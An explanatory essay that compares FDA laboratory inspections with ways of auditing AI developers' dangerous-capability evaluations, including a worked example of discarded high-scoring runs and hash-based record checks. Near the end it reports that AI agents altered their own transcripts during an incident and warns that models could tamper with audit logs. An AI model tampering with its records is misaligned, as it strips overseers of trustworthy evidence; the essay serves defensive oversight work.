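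A stronger proposal would keep recorded objections out of most lawsuits, as US law does for some safety analyses that hospitals prepare. Engineers could then write more freely, but people harmed by a model might lose the best proof that the company knew of the danger. A narrower rule would reassure engineers by stopping anyone from using a memo against its author. It would not reassure the company's lawyers, because the memo could still be used against the company.

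If developers had to write a dated memo for each release, the memo should quote any unresolved objections. If nobody objected, the people who ran the tests should sign a statement saying so. A reviewer can then interview the engineers privately and ask about anything they said but did not write down.

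## Testing whether the records are genuine

An engineer can honestly describe a test from a log that someone has altered, so a reviewer also has to check the log. The fullest precedent comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs. Its inspectors visit the laboratory, pick some of the reported results, and trace each one back to the sample and the machine that produced it, rather than relying on the company's summary of its trials.

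### What counts as a genuine record

FDA laboratory rules define raw data as the worksheets, records and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from original observations and are needed to reconstruct the study. A table of averages does not qualify, even if every figure in it is right.

The FDA judges records by five criteria known as ALCOA. The middle column of the table follows the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice (Nonclinical Laboratories)* (2025), a manual for inspectors of safety studies done before human trials. The last column gives a suggested equivalent for AI.

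| Criterion | Drug laboratory | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | A signature or initials, with a date, identify who made the observation | The log names the person or agent that started the run, with no shared accounts |
| Legible | The record is readable and permanent, and corrections leave the original entry visible | Old scores stay beside corrected ones, with the reason for the change |
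| Contemporaneous | Staff record the data at the time of the observation | The system writes the log during the run |
| Original | The record is the first recording of the data | The reviewer gets the full transcript, not a summary |
| Accurate | The data are true and complete | Regrading gives the same score, and no task is missing |

A record should also give the context for its numbers. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains that "23" is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams, and that the record should also identify the instrument, the user and the time. Similarly, a score of 23% on a hacking test is hard to interpret without the model checkpoint, the grader version and the time limit.

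Part 11 of the FDA's regulations, *Electronic Records; Electronic Signatures* (eCFR, 1997), requires an audit trail in which the computer independently records the time of every action that creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. A change must not hide what was there before, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record. The FDA also recommends that the people who can alter files and settings be independent of those responsible for the content. At an AI company, that would mean the evaluation team does not administer its own logs.

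Laboratories can exclude a test result only for a documented scientific reason, and they must keep the original on file with the investigation that justified excluding it. The FDA prohibits "testing into compliance", which means repeating a test until it passes, but companies still do it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists it among the practices cited in FDA warning letters since 2014, along with disabled audit trails, "unofficial" tests, and records signed by people who had not done the review.

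### Tracing one result

Suppose a company wants to sell a generic copy of a drug. Volunteers take the original and the copy, and a laboratory measures how much of each reaches their blood. An inspector could trace one volunteer's reported result in seven steps, most of which come from FDA (2018), the manual for inspecting such laboratories.

1. **The volunteer.** At the clinic, FDA inspectors compare the person's own records with the forms that the trial staff filled in.
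2. **The sample.** The inspector checks that the clinic shipped as many blood samples as the laboratory received and analysed. Freezer logs show who removed a sample, when, and how often it thawed.
3. **The instrument.** Maintenance and calibration records show whether the machine was working properly. The inspector also needs its original data file. The machine draws a peak whose area gives the amount of drug, and an analyst can change that area by moving the baseline under the peak. A printout would not reveal this.
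4. **The run.** Laboratories analyse samples in batches, called runs, that include control samples of known concentration. At least 67% of the controls should come within 15% of their true values.
5. **The audit trail.** The inspector checks that it was on during the analysis and who could turn it off, then looks for unexplained changes, deletions and repeats.
6. **The rejected runs.** Each one should appear in the study report with the reason for rejecting it.
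7. **The correspondence.** Messages may show that the drug company asked the laboratory to change the report.

In animal studies, inspectors follow selected animals from their arrival at the laboratory to the final examination of their tissue. When they can, inspectors also go with staff to fetch the data from the archive, which makes it harder for anyone to tidy the file beforehand.

*Analytical BA/BE Case Study* (Sanyal, 2022) describes an inspection in which the audit trail showed that someone had relabelled a control sample as an ordinary one after the analysis. Such a change can turn a failed run into a pass, and the final report would look normal. If five of a run's eight controls are within range (62.5%), the run fails. Relabelling one of the bad controls leaves five out of seven (71%), and the run passes.

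Sanyal also describes a laboratory that left a failed run out of its calculations because it "suspected" a processing error. The laboratory's own procedures required it to include failed runs unless it could identify a cause. Because the laboratory had broken a rule it had written in advance, the inspectors did not need to prove dishonesty.

### Powers and refusal

FDA inspectors can examine and copy paper and electronic records and inspect the equipment that produced them. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) explains that the agency usually announces research inspections but can arrive without notice if a warning might affect what it finds. Visits to commercial safety laboratories are unannounced by default.

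The FDA will not consider a study in support of an application if the laboratory refuses an inspection. Inspectors treat a partial refusal, such as withholding the master schedule (the list of all the laboratory's studies), as a refusal of the whole inspection. Refusal is also a federal crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Inspectors may seal suspicious records that they can't copy or review immediately.

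### Ranbaxy, Cetero and AveXis

**Ranbaxy**, an Indian maker of generic drugs, gave the FDA false dates for stability tests, which check how long a drug lasts in storage. In reports filed in 2006 and 2007, it claimed to have tested batches on schedule, but staff had done some tests weeks or months late and others within days of each other instead of months apart.

A former Ranbaxy executive exposed the fraud by alerting the FDA in 2005, and inspectors later found serious violations at two factories. On 13 May 2013, about eight years after that first warning, the company's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, four of which, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*, were for false statements to the FDA. It agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads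 Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013).

**Cetero Research** ran a laboratory in Houston that measured drugs in blood samples for other companies. It paid chemists for each run they completed, which rewarded cutting corners. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* reports that an employee told the company in April 2009 that chemists were falsifying data, then called the FDA in June. The employee had evidence of swapped control samples and a hidden filing system for failed runs.

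Cetero Research (2011) said instead that it had discovered the false times itself and reported them to the FDA. But it contacted the agency only after the employee had, so the whistleblower deserves most of the credit.

FDA inspectors arrived on 3 May 2010 and compared the laboratory's records with its electronic door log. FDA (2010) lists at least 1,900 instances between April 2005 and June 2009 in which technicians entered the building after they had supposedly started work on a sample. Chemists could write a false time in the laboratory records, but that did not change the door log. The inspectors also found many "prep" runs with no written procedure and no reliable record of which samples staff had used.

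The same FDA inspector had visited the laboratory many times without uncovering the fraud. Its records were unusually clean, while other laboratories' records contained many failed tests and explanations. A reviewer who receives a set of AI evaluation runs with no crashes should probably ask whether any crashed runs were left out.

About 100 approved drugs had relied at least partly on Cetero's tests. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* required drugmakers to repeat or reanalyse studies from April 2005 to February 2008 and to get an independent audit of those from the next 18 months. Cetero filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and its successor did so the following year. The FDA withdrew none of the drugs and found no sign that they had harmed patients. But by spring 2013, it had finished reviewing only 21 of the 53 drugs for which companies had sent new evidence.

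**AveXis**, a Novartis subsidiary, made Zolgensma, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle disease in infants. It gave the FDA manipulated results from mouse tests used in developing its manufacturing process. AveXis reported the problem itself, but only at the end of June 2019. It had learned of allegations of manipulation in March, and the FDA had approved the therapy in May. After the disclosure, FDA inspectors examined the laboratory. The agency kept the therapy on the market because the evidence from human trials still supported it, and closed the case in 2020 without a penalty.

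Routine inspection did not detect the fraud in any of these cases. Inspectors were much better at measuring the extent of a fraud once someone had told them where to look. An AI reviewer should therefore combine record checks with private interviews.

### Tracing an AI score

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved an average of 20 out of 100 hacking tasks over five runs. Its threshold for stronger safeguards is 25. The reviewer could trace the score like this:

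1. Get a list of every run from the system that assigns computing power, not from the evaluation team. This is the closest equivalent to Cetero's door log. It shows that staff started nine runs.
2. Watch an engineer retrieve the transcripts for all nine, and check that each task has one.
3. Confirm that every run used the same checkpoint, and that it is the one named in the report.
4. Find out which version of the grader scored each run, then regrade all the transcripts with the current version.
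5. Read the audit trail for changed scores, deleted files and altered settings.
6. Check the stated reason for each discarded run against a record that the evaluation team does not control.

The table shows what the reviewer might find.

| Run | Original score | Reason for leaving it out | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 5 and 9 | 18 to 22, average 20 | Reported | Regrading gives the same scores |
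| 3 | 34 | Grader accepted wrong answers | True; the corrected score is 21 |
| 6 | 36 | Grader accepted wrong answers | Corrected score is 35; the model had twice the usual time |
| 7 | 32 | Server fault | No fault in the server log; the model had twice the usual time |
| 8 | None | Crashed after 40 tasks | True; the model had solved 8 |

Eight runs finished, and the three that staff discarded had the three highest scores. If the scores had played no part in the choice, the chance of this would be:

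1 / C(8,3) = 1/56 ≈ 1.8%

Run 3 had a real fault, and run 8 is consistent with the published average. The problem is runs 6 and 7, in which the model had twice the time and averaged 33.5, well above the threshold. That justifies a closer look, but it doesn't prove misconduct.

The reported average is therefore accurate for the shorter time limit but does not support the claim that the model is below the threshold. The reviewer can reject that claim without deciding whether someone hid the longer runs or an engineer blamed the wrong fault. Averaging all eight completed runs would be a mistake because it would mix two different tests.

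### What a hash can prove

The reviewer can confirm that the checkpoint is the right one by comparing hashes, which act as fingerprints of files. With SHA-256, a common method, changing one character in a file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the hash of the stored checkpoint matches the one logged at the start of each run, the reviewer can establish that the weights are the same without seeing them.

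A hash is useful against a dishonest developer only if someone else holds a copy of it, because a developer that alters a transcript can also replace the old hash in its records with a new one. The developer should send the hashes to an outsider soon after each run. It could hash each of the 840 transcripts in the example, list the hashes, and send the reviewer a single hash of the list. Any later change to a transcript would change its hash, and therefore the hash of the list. A reviewer who arrives without such a record can still hash the important logs on the first day, much as an FDA inspector seals a filing cabinet.

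A hash can't show that a record was true when it was made. Cetero's chemists could have hashed their false times every evening, and every hash would have matched years later. Hashes also don't reveal a run that was left off the list. The FDA recommends numbered pages and forms because a gap in the numbers shows that one is missing. An AI company's scheduler could give every run a consecutive number before it starts and send that number to the reviewer immediately. A developer that deleted run 6 would have to explain the gap.

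### How far the comparison holds

The largest difference is that drug studies have protocols. Researchers write down the method before they start, and an FDA inspector compares the final report with it. US law has also required companies to register most drug trials publicly since 2007, so it is hard to abandon a trial unnoticed. AI developers have no settled protocols or public register for dangerous capability tests, so the staff in the example may not have broken any rule by dropping runs 6 and 7.

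A developer could fix much of this without waiting for a standard. Before the first run, it could write down the number of runs, the time limit, the grader version and the acceptable reasons for discarding a run, then send the reviewer a hash of the plan. It could still change the plan but would have to explain why. This approach would suit a final test better than early research, where staff need to try things.

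The model under test can also tamper with the records, a threat that the drug rules did not anticipate. OpenAI's agents altered their own transcripts during the Hugging Face incident. An audit trail offers little protection if the model can write to it, or if another copy of the model maintains the logging code. The logs should go straight to a system that the model can't reach and where no one can overwrite an entry.

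AI test results are easier to check than drug study results in one respect, because a reviewer with the original checkpoint can rerun the test at any time. Blood samples deteriorate, and repeating a drug study may mean giving the drug to more volunteers. The new AI score won't match the original exactly, since a model's answers vary between runs. A model that averages 20 out of 100 could score up to about eight points higher or lower by chance, so a rerun would catch a large falsification but not a small one.

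The FDA inspected only about 1% of clinical trial sites between 2000 and 2005, by an official estimate. Federal regulations did not require these inspections, according to HHS OIG (2007), so the agency decided when to do them. It aims to visit safety laboratories about every two years and to audit at least one completed study each time. Its inspections of blood-testing laboratories usually take about a week, and inspectors normally don't check every record. If one of a laboratory's 50 studies is false, auditing one at random has a 2% chance of finding it.

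Frontier AI has far fewer companies to inspect, so reviewers could check a much larger share of the important results. They would also have to visit more often, because a developer that puts out a major release roughly every 110 days would release six or seven models between inspections two years apart.

Most AI reviewers can't fine a developer or stop a release, but they could still adopt the FDA's rule on partial refusal. If a developer supplies the five reported runs but withholds the list of all nine, the reviewer should give the score no weight in the safety case.
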